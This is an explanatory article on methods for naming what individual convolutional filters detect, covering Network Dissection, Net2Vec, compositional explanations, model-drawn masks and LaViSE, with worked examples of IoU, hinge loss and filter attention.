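# Naming what convolutional filters detect, and how the methods compare with masking baselines

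## Filters, activation maps and what it takes to name one

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model for images and other grid-like data that builds its output from many small pattern detectors, called filters. Nobody chooses what each filter detects. It is a by-product of training, which adjusts the weights of all the filters together until the network does its task well, such as sorting photographs into categories. Some of the resulting patterns are easy to recognise. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) show a filter that responds to table lamps in a network for classifying places, and another that responds to bicycle wheels in a network for classifying objects.

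Filter naming means finding a word or phrase for what a single filter detects, using a procedure that can cover a whole layer without a person studying each filter. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat such a name as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation, so someone who knows the name should be able to predict which images make the filter respond strongly and which do not.

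### From filter to active region

A filter is a small block of weights. The network slides it across the input, and at each position multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The resulting grid of numbers, one per position, is the filter's activation map for the image. Its values are high where the input resembles the filter's pattern. The first layer takes pixels as input and each later layer takes the activation maps of the layer before, so later filters can respond to combinations of what earlier ones detect.

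ResNet-18 makes a convenient example. It is the 18-layer member of a family of image classifiers that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced. Its standard input is a square of 224 by 224 pixels. Early on it has 64 filters per layer with maps of 56 by 56 values; each time the grid halves in size the number of filters doubles, until the last stage has 512 filters per layer on a 7 by 7 grid. A filter in the last convolutional layer holds 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights, and its activation map for one image has just 49 values. The network then averages those 49 values into one number per filter and classifies the image from the 512 averages. (A complication that papers tend to pass over: each ResNet block adds its own input back to the result of its convolutions and sets negative values to zero. Methods that read the end of a stage take this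 sum as the filter's map.)

Papers also call a filter a unit, a channel or a neuron. "Neuron" often means the filter's activation averaged over positions, which doesn't show where in the image the filter responded.

A 7 by 7 grid is coarse. Each cell stands for a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, although the pixels that influence its value reach well beyond that patch. To line the map up with the image, Bau and colleagues enlarge it by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new points with weighted averages of their neighbours. Then they cut it at a threshold. For each filter $k$ they collect every value it outputs, at every position in every image of a dataset, and pick the level $T_k$ that only 0.5% of those values exceed:

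$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

A filter's active region is the part of the image where its enlarged activation map reaches the threshold $T_k$. Each filter needs its own threshold because some filters output much larger numbers than others.

The 0.5% threshold is strict. With 10,000 images, a filter in the last layer of ResNet-18 produces 490,000 values, of which 2,450 pass. That is about one grid cell for every four images, so in most images the filter has no active region. The threshold is also a convention, which later papers kept largely so that their results would be comparable. The network itself doesn't apply this threshold, and values below it are used in the next computation like any others. An active region therefore describes a filter at its strongest, which may or may not be typical of what it contributes the rest of the time.

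### Three steps, and several things called a mask

To name a filter, a method has to find images that strongly activate it, identify which part of those images matters, and describe that part in words. Finding the images is mostly routine and involves running a probe dataset through the network, recording the filter's responses, and keeping the top-activating images. The methods differ in how they choose the region and the words.

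Errors at one step carry into the next. Suppose a filter detects lamps and its top-activating images are all bedrooms with a lit lamp. If a method passes the whole images to the naming step, "bedroom" fits them about as well as "lamp". A very tight crop might leave only a bright cone that nobody could identify. And if the probe dataset contained no lamps, the method couldn't recover the right name however well it chose regions or words.

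Much of the disagreement over the middle step concerns masks, a word that authors use for different objects. An annotation mask outlines where a concept appears in an image, though in some datasets it is only a filled rectangle. A person or another model draws it without using the network under study. The active region is also a mask in the sense that it divides the image into inside and outside, but it comes from the filter. Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, names a filter by matching active regions to annotation masks.

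In *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention*, Yang, Kim and Joo (2022) define image masking and activation masking as baselines for their own method, LaViSE. Image masking sets every pixel outside the target filter's active region to zero, then runs the masked image through the network. Activation masking runs the intact image through the network, then sets all filters' activations outside that region to zero. Both use the same threshold. Image masking gives the network an input unlike its training photographs, with an artificial edge where the region stops. In activation masking, the remaining values were computed from the whole image, so they still contain information about the region's surroundings.

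A learned mask is different again. An algorithm searches for the region of an image whose keeping or removal most changes some chosen output, and the region it settles on is the mask. This makes a learned mask a form of attribution, the general term for a score of how much each pixel, region or filter contributed to an output. One simple version, which Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, use between filters, multiplies each activation by the sensitivity of the output to it:

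$$A = \sum_p f_p \, \frac{\partial O}{\partial f_p}$$

Here $f_p$ is the earlier filter's activation at position $p$, and $O$ is the later filter's activation map summed over its positions. A filter can have a high activation but an attribution near zero if $O$ hardly depends on it, so activation maps and attributions can highlight different parts of the same image.

Saliency usually means pixel-level attribution, displayed as a heat map. Yang and colleagues object that these maps can follow low-level features such as edges, and that they leave the viewer to guess what the highlighted part means. Attention is a set of weights that scale parts of a computation's input before the computation uses them. In LaViSE's filter attention, each weight is the similarity between a filter's activation map and the activation map of the filter to be named. A large weight indicates that the two filters respond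 in the same places, but it doesn't measure what either contributed to the network's answer.

### Measuring a match

Intersection over union, or IoU, is the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together: 1 for identical regions, 0 for regions that do not touch. For a filter $k$ and a concept $c$, Bau and colleagues add up both areas over the images of the dataset before dividing,

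$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the active region in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ the annotation mask. Precision is the share of a method's picks that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct items that it picked.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate all of them with a toy filter that responds to pets. The dataset has six images (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo), and the filter is active on the first three. They treat a candidate name as a prediction of when the filter is active, so recall is the share of active images that show the concept, and precision is the share of images showing the concept on which the filter is active.

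| Candidate name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both recall and precision are needed to tell "pet" from "animal" and "cat", because "animal" can score as well as "pet" on recall and "cat" can score as well on precision. A very common check on a name is to show people the top-activating images and ask whether the name fits. This measures only recall in this sense, so a name that is far too general can easily pass.

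### Getting from a region to words

A word embedding assigns each word a vector, or list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. LaViSE uses GloVe, a ready-made embedding with 400,000 words and 300 numbers per word. This is useful for naming because a tool that learns to turn image regions into word vectors can output a vector close to a word it never had a picture for. Yang and colleagues give the example of a dataset that has the label "football" but not "stadium" or "referee", which probably appear in the same photographs. However, closeness in the embedding reflects how people use words, so neighbouring words can name things that look nothing alike.

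Image-text models place pictures and words in one shared space. The best known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained its image encoder and text encoder on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairings and lower that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones, which number about a billion in a batch of 32,768. The trained model can score any image against any phrase. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples. For filter naming, CLIP removes the need for a fixed list of annotated concepts.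 However, it is a separate network from the one being examined, so its scores describe the pictures it is given and relate to the filter only through the choice of picture and region.

### Two meanings of "without labels"

Papers on filter naming often describe their methods as working without labels, which can mean two different things. One is that the examined network's own data, which Yang and colleagues call the target dataset, has no annotations or is unavailable. One of their target datasets consists of roughly 80,000 photographs that US politicians posted on Facebook. It includes each politician's gender and party but no annotations of what the photographs show.

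It can also mean that a concept was missing from the annotations used to build the naming tool, which in LaViSE come from a labelled reference dataset. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained the tool on 70% of the 1,208 usable object categories in Visual Genome, a collection of everyday photographs, and left the remaining 30%, about 360, for it to discover.

A method can satisfy one claim and fail the other. Network Dissection needs no annotations for the data on which a network was trained, because it uses its own labelled images. As Bau and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot return a concept that those images lack. A method that satisfies either claim may still rely on labels that people supplied elsewhere. LaViSE learns from its reference dataset, and CLIP learns from text that accompanied images online. Radford and colleagues note that researchers have called closely related ways of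 learning from such text unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised.

### Filters with several meanings, and names with no answer key

Many filters are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, so they don't fit the assumption so far that a filter has one thing to name. Hesse and colleagues describe one such filter, number 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, which responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflower. They mention two possible causes. The network may represent concepts as combinations of filters that don't correspond to single filters. Or it may have more concepts to represent than filters, and so use one filter for several concepts, which should do least harm when those concepts rarely appear together.

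Clocks and cauliflower might share some visual texture that people overlook, in which case the filter would have a single meaning. To check, Hesse and colleagues computed how much each filter in the preceding layer contributed to filter 1660, once for clock images and once for cauliflower images. The two lists of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.47, which is weak evidence on its own because it is only just under the 0.5 cut-off they had chosen for calling a filter polysemantic. They got better evidence by splitting such filters in two, deleting the connections that served one concept or the other. Over all the filters in that layer that met their definition, the new filters averaged 114% and 125% of the original activation on their own class of image, and slightly negative values (−9% and −21%) on the other class.

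If a filter has several meanings, a single label will cover one of them or blur them together. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) considers many filters in intermediate layers polysemantic, so it offers several labels per filter and drops any that CLIP scores as near-duplicates. *LINE* (2026), which refines its names over repeated rounds, still lists among its limitations that the search may pursue only one direction when a filter has several. A single concept can also involve several filters. In their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) report work by Fong and colleagues in which a weighted combination of filters represented a concept better than any single filter did.

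Even when a filter has one clear meaning, there is no correct label to check a proposed name against, because nobody assigned the filter a meaning the way people label training photographs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this in the appendix to their paper, and count a concept as correct if its annotation mask overlaps the filter's active region by enough. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead generates synthetic pictures of the proposed concept and measures whether the filter responds to them.

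Human judgement is a substitute too, and people do not fully agree. Bau and colleagues had raters look at highlighted patches for the filters of AlexNet, an older and smaller classifier. A second group accepted between 76% and 91% of the descriptions people had written, depending on the layer. Those figures cover only filters already counted as interpretable, which were 194 of the 256 in the last convolutional layer. For one filter in the layer before, a person had written "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection returned "crosswalk". Either could be a fair description of the same patches. Images of window blinds or ploughed fields might show which fits better, but only if the dataset contains some.

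## Network Dissection: matching active regions to human-drawn masks

Bau and colleagues built Network Dissection to measure how closely the filters in a whole layer match concepts that people recognise. The measurement also names each filter after the concept whose masks best match its active regions. The method needs no training of its own. The network processes the probe images once, and the annotations provide all the information about what those images show.

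### Broden and the score

The annotations come from Broden (for "broadly and densely labeled"), a probe dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. It covers 1,197 concepts: 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. (Those counts add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one category.) To combine the collections, they merged synonyms, ignored positions such as "left", and removed 29 overly general terms such as "machine" for a car. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled cat, leg and black.

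The number of sample images varies widely between types of label. Objects average 491 images each and scenes only 38, while each colour has about 59,000 because software rather than people assigned the colours. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image and have no outline.

The threshold and the dataset-wide IoU are as described earlier, except that the sums for a concept run only over images with at least one label from the concept's category. Some images have no texture labels, and a filter for stripes shouldn't score lower for responding to stripes that nobody labelled.

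Suppose that over those images a filter's active regions add up to 5,000 pixels, the masks for "sky" add up to 20,000, and the two share 3,000. Together they cover 5,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 = 22,000 pixels, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{3{,}000}{22{,}000} \approx 0.14$$

With 5,000 active pixels and 20,000 sky pixels, the score couldn't exceed 5,000/20,000 = 0.25 even if every active pixel were sky. Suppose "airplane" covers 4,000 pixels and shares 1,500 with the filter. It scores 1,500/7,500 = 0.20, higher than sky, although twice as many of the active pixels lie on sky. IoU favours concepts whose total area is close to the filter's own.

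The best-scoring concept becomes the filter's name if its IoU exceeds 0.04, a lenient cut-off. In the sky example, 962 shared pixels would be enough, so about four fifths of the active region could lie on something else. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes how many filters get a name but not how networks rank against each other. This supports using the method to compare networks, which was their aim, but has little bearing on whether a particular filter with a score of 0.05 has the right name.

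### How good the names are, and where they turn up

The rater study mentioned earlier also tested the names Network Dissection gave to filters. Raters saw 15 images per filter and judged whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. The network was an AlexNet trained to classify places. The table again covers only the filters counted as interpretable.

| Convolutional layer | Filters covered | Human phrase accepted | Network Dissection name accepted |
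|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to Broden, which has too few colours and textures to describe what filters there detect. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, splits the figures by type of concept. In the last layer, raters accepted 75% of the names for object filters. For texture filters in the same layer, they accepted only 39% of the names but 96% of the human phrases. So the names are most reliable for objects in late layers, though even there raters rejected about one in four in a fairly easy test.

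The kinds of concept that filters detect change with depth. Of the 57 filters covered in the first layer, 36 detect colours, and of the 194 in the last layer, 114 detect objects. Bau and colleagues compare networks by counting unique detectors, meaning the different concepts that at least one filter in a layer matches. ResNet had the most and AlexNet the fewest. Training on places gave more unique detectors than training on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour.

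A filter's name may also stop fitting after further training. Zhou and colleagues trained an ImageNet-trained AlexNet further on places. Only 139 of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer kept their concept, and one that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls.

### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues quote earlier work that had found "no distinction" between individual filters and random mixtures of them. If that were true, choosing to name individual filters rather than mixtures would be arbitrary.

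At each position in the image, the 256 filters of AlexNet's last convolutional layer output 256 numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with 256 axes, one per filter. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation $Q$ to this space. Each new axis is then a weighted mixture of all the old filters. The rotation destroys no information, because the rest of the network can undo it. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output and $g$ the remaining computation, then

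$$g'(r) = g(Q^{T} r), \qquad r = Q f(x)$$

gives the same answers as the original network. If concepts lay in most directions, the rotated layer should have had about as many unique detectors as before. It had 80% fewer, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and found a drop in both. To check that a network can learn from the rotated layer, they also retrained the upper layers of a network that started at 50.3% accuracy. It reached 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with rotated ones.

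This is good evidence that filters match human concepts much better than arbitrary directions do, and it is the main justification for naming filters one at a time. It shows only that a filter beats a random direction, not that it is the best direction for its concept. Zhou and colleagues also noticed that for some concepts, such as heads, the top-activating images of a random mixture looked as consistent as those of a real filter, even though the mixture's IoU over the whole dataset was lower. The "no distinction" view may have arisen from judging by top images alone.

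### Concepts spread over several filters

If a layer has fewer filters than the network has concepts, some concepts must be combinations of filters. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, look for such combinations by reversing the direction of the search. Network Dissection takes a filter and looks for a concept, whereas Net2Vec takes a concept and learns which filters, in which proportions, reproduce its annotation masks:

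$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

$A_k(x)$ is the activation map of filter $k$ and $T_k$ is its usual threshold, so the bracketed term is 1 inside the active region and 0 outside. The function $\sigma$ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a pixel counts as part of the concept if that value exceeds one half. Fong and Vedaldi learned one set of weights for each of the 682 Broden concepts with outlines, using an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They then compared these weighted combinations with the best single filter on images held back from training.

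On those images, the weighted combination matched or beat the best single filter for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in the fifth. In a second task, deciding whether a concept appears anywhere in an image, the figure was between 85% and 90% in every layer. On average, the combinations improved performance by a factor of two to four in networks trained with labels and five to six in networks trained without them.

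Combinations of filters can be expected to have some advantage over single filters, because adjusting 256 weights allows more freedom than picking one filter. That freedom also leads to overfitting, which Fong and Vedaldi blame for most of the cases where combinations did worse. The concepts in those cases had very few training images or covered less than 1% of the picture. The number of filters needed is more informative than the advantage itself. When combinations used only the top-weighted filters of the last convolutional layer, outlining performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

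A single filter can also match several concepts. Filter 66 in that layer responds to the torsos of sheep, cows and horses, and about 15% of first-layer filters were the best single match for at least 20 concepts each. In many pictures of dogs, the active region of the best single filter for "dog" doesn't overlap the dog at all, often because no activation passes the threshold. The dataset-wide IoU hides these misses because it pools all the images into one fraction.

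None of this contradicts the rotation test, because a filter can match "dog" far better than a random mixture of filters does and still account for only part of how the network represents dogs. The two views also partly agree on which filters matter. In the last convolutional layer, a filter's own IoU correlated significantly with its learned weight for about 82% of concepts. Calling a filter a "dog detector" is defensible if it means that the filter contributes to detecting dogs, but usually wrong if it means that the network detects dogs through that filter alone.

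### Names with AND, OR and NOT

Net2Vec lets several filters represent one concept, whereas *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) can describe a single filter with concepts joined by logical operators. It names one filter "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The score is still the IoU between the active region and the pixels for which the formula is true.

With more than a thousand concepts, there are too many formulas to test them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. The search starts with single concepts. In each round, it extends the formulas it has kept by one concept, scores the results, and keeps the best ten. They applied it to the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places. The mean IoU was 0.059 with a single concept per name, which is Network Dissection, and 0.099 with up to ten concepts. An increase was inevitable because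 the search can still choose shorter formulas when longer ones are allowed, so the size of the increase (68%) is less informative than what the formulas contain.

Network Dissection, for example, names filter 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula lists pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, excludes football fields and railings, and reaches an IoU of 0.17. So the filter detects sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the nearest single word. The search cannot generalise, so readers have to infer "sports grounds" from the list themselves.

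Mu and Andreas inspected 128 filters by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones. Among the 88 meaningful filters, 28 had formulas whose words don't obviously belong together. For example, the filter labeled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no annotation. When the vocabulary lacks the right word, the search still returns a formula, and a person has to look at the pictures to work out what the filter responds to.

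Later work found two further weaknesses. The first is that beam search discards formulas early that might have led to better ones. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduces a search that provably finds the best formula under the usual restrictions on its structure, and reports that 10–40% of earlier results were not the best available where concepts overlap. The second is that the 0.5% threshold fits a formula only to a filter's highest activations and leaves out the rest. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) groups a filter's activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each.

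### Masks drawn by a model

All of these methods need annotation masks. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for filter descriptions, lists this as a limitation of both Network Dissection and compositional explanations. Yang and colleagues avoid this limitation in LaViSE by learning to name regions. Another option is to keep the matching and use a model to draw the masks.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), a second paper by the same two authors, takes this approach. The user lists concepts in plain words, and an open-vocabulary segmentation model assigns one of those words to every pixel. Such a model relates image regions to text, so it can outline things it had no labelled examples of. The user can supply several lists, such as species, colours and body parts, and get a separate set of masks for each. The method then runs the usual search for a formula, with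 at most three concepts and five activation ranges per filter.

La Rosa and Gilpin first tried model-made masks on a ResNet-18 trained on places, where human masks also exist. The scores barely changed. In the highest activation range, the mean IoU was 0.079 with model-made masks and 0.070 with human ones. Each score measures agreement with the masks used in that search, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better name.

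The names differ more than the scores do. From the lowest activation range to the highest, the two kinds of mask led to the same labels in 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of cases. Agreement is therefore worst for a filter's strongest responses, the part that Network Dissection was designed to name. (In the lowest range the search tends to settle on the same uninformative formula for many filters, so high agreement there means little.)

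Some disagreements are errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. More often the two names are closely related, as when human masks gave "CD player" for one filter and the model's masks gave "video player". La Rosa and Gilpin attribute 12% of the concepts to such differences in how finely people and the model divide things up. Another 17% were mismatched concepts that often appear in the same images, and 19% were mismatched concepts that rarely or never appear together. In some of that 19%, the filter seemed to respond to a pattern that was on neither list.

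A network for classifying bird species is a harder test, because La Rosa and Gilpin had no relevant human-drawn masks for it. They ran the network on the everyday photographs of ADE20K, an annotated collection, and used the masks that come with it. One filter was named "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, far above the averages for the place network. The filter may really respond to pool tables, but the network never has to process one when classifying birds, so the name doesn't explain what the filter detects in bird photographs.

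They then asked 100 people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. On the bird network, the model-made masks scored 4.30 for relevance to the task, and the ADE20K masks scored 1.51. A segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary scored 2.59 for relevance but 3.83 for how well the named concepts matched the highlighted regions, higher than the open-vocabulary version's 3.32. Its names were often just "bird", which is correct for a picture of a bird but doesn't help tell species apart.

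Even an open vocabulary contains only the concepts someone listed. One filter in the place network appeared to detect shop windows, which ADE20K doesn't label, and both kinds of mask led to names such as "trade name". When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts and generated the masks again, the new words entered the formula and the IoU rose. The search can leave out a suggested concept that fits worse, so the user can't dictate the answer, but someone first had to look at the filter and suspect that it detected shop windows.

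### Where no annotations exist

In medical images, the missing concepts may be ones that only specialists could outline. Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2019), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, applied Network Dissection to three networks that mark tumours in brain scans. Their dataset has masks for the tumour and its parts, but none for healthy anatomy. For explicit concepts, such as the tumour core or the surrounding swelling, they computed the IoU between a filter's active region and the mask. For implicit concepts, which have no masks, they looked at the highlighted region and decided what it was. One filter seemed to pick out white and grey matter, which the network was not trained to find.

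The existence of such filters is interesting because an implicit concept can't be a copy of the training labels. The evidence for the names is weaker. Nobody measured how well the white-and-grey-matter region matched that tissue, and Natekar and colleagues present examples without counting how many filters have a recognisable concept. They also chose a looser threshold (the top 1% of values) because it gave the best results by eye and by overlap with the labels, then removed specks from each region and kept only the largest connected piece inside the brain. These steps make the regions easier to recognise, but they also make the scores not comparable with those of Bau and colleagues.

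In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) had people do the naming instead of using annotation masks. They added a small network to a bird classifier to condense 4,096 features into five per species, with almost no change in accuracy. An attribution method then mapped the part of the photograph behind each feature, so the maps showed condensed features rather than raw filters. Five annotators each worked through the maps for 12 species. They saw all the important maps for a species together, without knowing which feature each came from. They sorted the maps into groups, named the groups, and left out any maps that made no sense to them.

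For most species, the annotators left between 20% and 40% of the maps unnamed. Usually either all five named a map or none did. They tended not to name maps that highlighted the edge of the image or an indistinct patch of background. A method that returns its best-scoring concept would have named those too, unless it applied a cut-off.

The named maps also provide independent evidence about features with several meanings. On average, only about half of a feature's named maps fell under its most common name, even though the added network's training had pushed the features to be independent. This may be partly because some annotators split their groups more finely than others. For example, one person used "wing" for maps that another divided into "open wing" and "body".

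The annotators agreed more on how to group the maps than on what to call the groups. When each group from one annotator could match at most one group from another, the matches accounted for 78% of the maps that both had named. This rose to 91% when one broad group could match several narrow ones. Matched groups had names with the same meaning in only 57% of cases, but in about 98% the names at least overlapped in meaning, as "wing" and "open wing" do. So a test that accepts only one exact word as a filter's name would mark down people who had seen the same thing in the same picture.

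## LaViSE: naming a filter with the help of the filters that respond with it

Unlike Network Dissection, Yang and colleagues' LaViSE (Latent Visual Semantic Explainer) needs annotation masks only to train an additional model, the explainer. Once trained, the explainer turns a network's features into a word vector without using masks. LaViSE does not change the examined network.

### Training the explainer

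Take a ResNet-18 and remove its final classification step. For any photograph, the rest of the network outputs 512 activation maps on a 7 by 7 grid. Training the explainer then goes through the annotated photographs of the reference dataset:

1. Run the whole photograph through the network to get its activation maps, $F$.
2. For each annotated object, shrink its mask to the 7 by 7 grid and multiply every activation map by it. Values inside the outline stay and values outside become zero.
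3. Feed the result to the explainer, which outputs a vector $\hat v$ of 300 numbers.
4. Compare $\hat v$ with the GloVe vector of the object's name, and adjust the explainer to bring the two closer.

In these steps, the explainer learns what a dog looks like across all 512 filters together, without reference to any single filter. Since the filters differ between networks and between layers, each layer of each network needs its own explainer.

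The quality of the masks depends on the reference dataset. COCO, a collection of more than 200,000 everyday photographs, has pixel-level outlines for 80 kinds of object. Visual Genome has only boxes, which Yang and colleagues fill in to make rectangular masks. A box around a dining table also contains plates and perhaps the people behind it, so the explainer learns "table" partly from those. If a dataset has just one label per image, the mask is the whole image.

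The explainer's training minimises a hinge rank loss, which Yang and colleagues adapted from DeViSE, a 2013 model that also maps images to word vectors:

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{k^*} \sum_j \sum_{c \neq t_j} \max\left(0,\; 1 - v_{t_j}^{\top}\hat v + v_c^{\top}\hat v\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the explainer's weights, $t_j$ is the name of the $j$-th annotated object, and $c$ runs over all the other annotated concepts. The product $v_{t_j}^{\top}\hat v$ is the similarity between the explainer's output and the right word, and $v_c^{\top}\hat v$ is its similarity to a wrong one. A term is zero if the first similarity exceeds the second by at least 1. Otherwise, it equals 1 minus the difference between them. The factor $1/k^*$ only rescales the total.

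Suppose the masked region shows a dog, and the output has a similarity of 0.8 to "dog", 0.6 to "cat" and −0.3 to "bicycle". The term for "cat" is 1 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.8. The term for "bicycle" is 1 − 0.8 − 0.3 = −0.1, which the maximum replaces with zero. Training therefore continues to separate "dog" from "cat", while "bicycle" adds nothing to the loss.

A lead of 1 is hard to reach. Yang and colleagues scale the word vectors to length 1. If the explainer's output also has length 1, its lead for one word over another can't exceed the distance between the two word vectors, which is below 1 whenever their cosine similarity is above 0.5. For related words such as "car" and "truck", the loss may therefore never reach zero, and training keeps pushing the output for a car away from "truck". Only annotated concepts serve as wrong answers, so if nobody annotated "puppy", nothing stops the explainer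 from placing dogs closer to "puppy" than to "dog".

### Filter attention

To name one filter, LaViSE needs an input that represents that filter and that the explainer can still interpret. Yang and colleagues report that keeping the target filter's activation map and setting the other 511 to zero performed very poorly. They suggest that many filters capture a visual feature together, which fits Fong and Vedaldi's finding that most concepts need several filters. A mismatch with the training data may be a simpler contributing cause, since the explainer always received the activations of all the filters during training.

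LaViSE therefore keeps every filter and scales it by how closely its activation map resembles the target's. For a target filter $u$ and any filter $k$,

$$F_k^{\text{att}} = a(F_u, F_k) \cdot F_k$$

where $a$ is the cosine similarity of the two maps, with each map written out as one long list of numbers. The weights need no training. They lie between 0 and 1, because the maps at the end of a ResNet stage contain no negative values.

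Imagine a grid of only four cells and a layer of four filters.

| Filter | Activation map | Weight | Map the explainer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | (3, 1, 0, 0) |
| B | (6, 2, 0, 0) | 1 | (6, 2, 0, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 5, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| D | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0.63 | (1.26, 1.26, 1.26, 1.26) |

Filter B responds in the same cells as the target and in the same proportions, so its weight is 1 and it keeps its full strength. Filter C responds only where the target doesn't, so its weight is 0 and it contributes nothing. For filter D, the products of matching cells add up to 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8, and the Euclidean lengths of the two lists are √10 and 4, so the weight is 8 / (3.16 × 4) ≈ 0.63.

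As printed, the formula gives each filter a single weight, so D shrinks by the same factor in all four cells and stays active in the two where the target outputs zero. Yang and colleagues call the target's map a "spatial attention", which suggests that it suppresses D in those two cells. Multiplying D by the target's map cell by cell would have done so, giving (6, 2, 0, 0). Filter attention instead weights whole filters, so the explainer still receives some information from parts of the image where the target doesn't respond.

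The amount of background included depends on how widely the target filter responds. If the target is equally active in $n$ of the 49 cells of a real grid, a filter that is equally active everywhere gets a weight of $\sqrt{n}/7$, which is 0.14 for one cell and 0.49 for twelve. So a target with a small, sharp response excludes most of the background, while one that responds to a large area includes about half of it. In either case the input differs from the training examples, where every filter was zero outside the mask.

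LaViSE also cannot distinguish filter B from the target using these maps, because B's map is an exact multiple of the target's. Every cosine is the same whichever of the two is the target, so the explainer receives identical input for both. For example, if one filter responds to dogs' fur and the other to collars, LaViSE would give both the same words for a photograph where fur and collar fall into the same cells. This could easily happen with small objects on so coarse a grid. The two filters can then get different names only if LaViSE can distinguish them using other photographs among their top-activating images.

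### From vectors to a list of words

The explainer produces one vector per image, so LaViSE combines the results from several images by a vote. It takes the filter's $p$ top-activating images and, for each, finds the $s$ words whose GloVe vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the explainer's output. It then ranks the $s \times p$ words by how often each occurs, and the user decides how many to keep. Yang and colleagues found that the method worked well with 5 to 25 images and that the choice of $s$ made little difference.

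The vote ignores how close each word was. Suppose $s$ is 2 and $p$ is 5, with "bus" the closest word for three images, "truck" the closest for the other two, and "vehicle" the second closest for all five. "Vehicle" wins with five votes, which is right if the filter detects vehicles in general but too broad if it detects buses and responds to the trucks only because they look similar. For a polysemantic filter, the ranking depends on how many of the top images show each meaning. If 20 of 25 images show clocks and 5 show cauliflower, the words for cauliflower may rank too low to be kept.

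LaViSE gives each filter a set of separate words rather than a phrase. Yang and colleagues give examples for a network whose target dataset was the collection of politicians' Facebook photographs. One filter got "car, driver, vehicle, bus, truck" and another "table, plate, tray, kitchen, dish". A third got "shirt, team, field, player, letters", which could describe sports shirts, printing on clothes or team photographs. The reader has to look at the images to decide which.

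### Words that had no annotations

Because the explainer outputs a word vector, the nearest word may be one it never trained on. Suppose the reference dataset labels horses and tigers but not zebras. A zebra activates many of the same filters as a horse, and probably a few that respond to a tiger's stripes. The output should then land among the animal words, which include "zebra". This works to the extent that people use the names of similar-looking things in similar ways.

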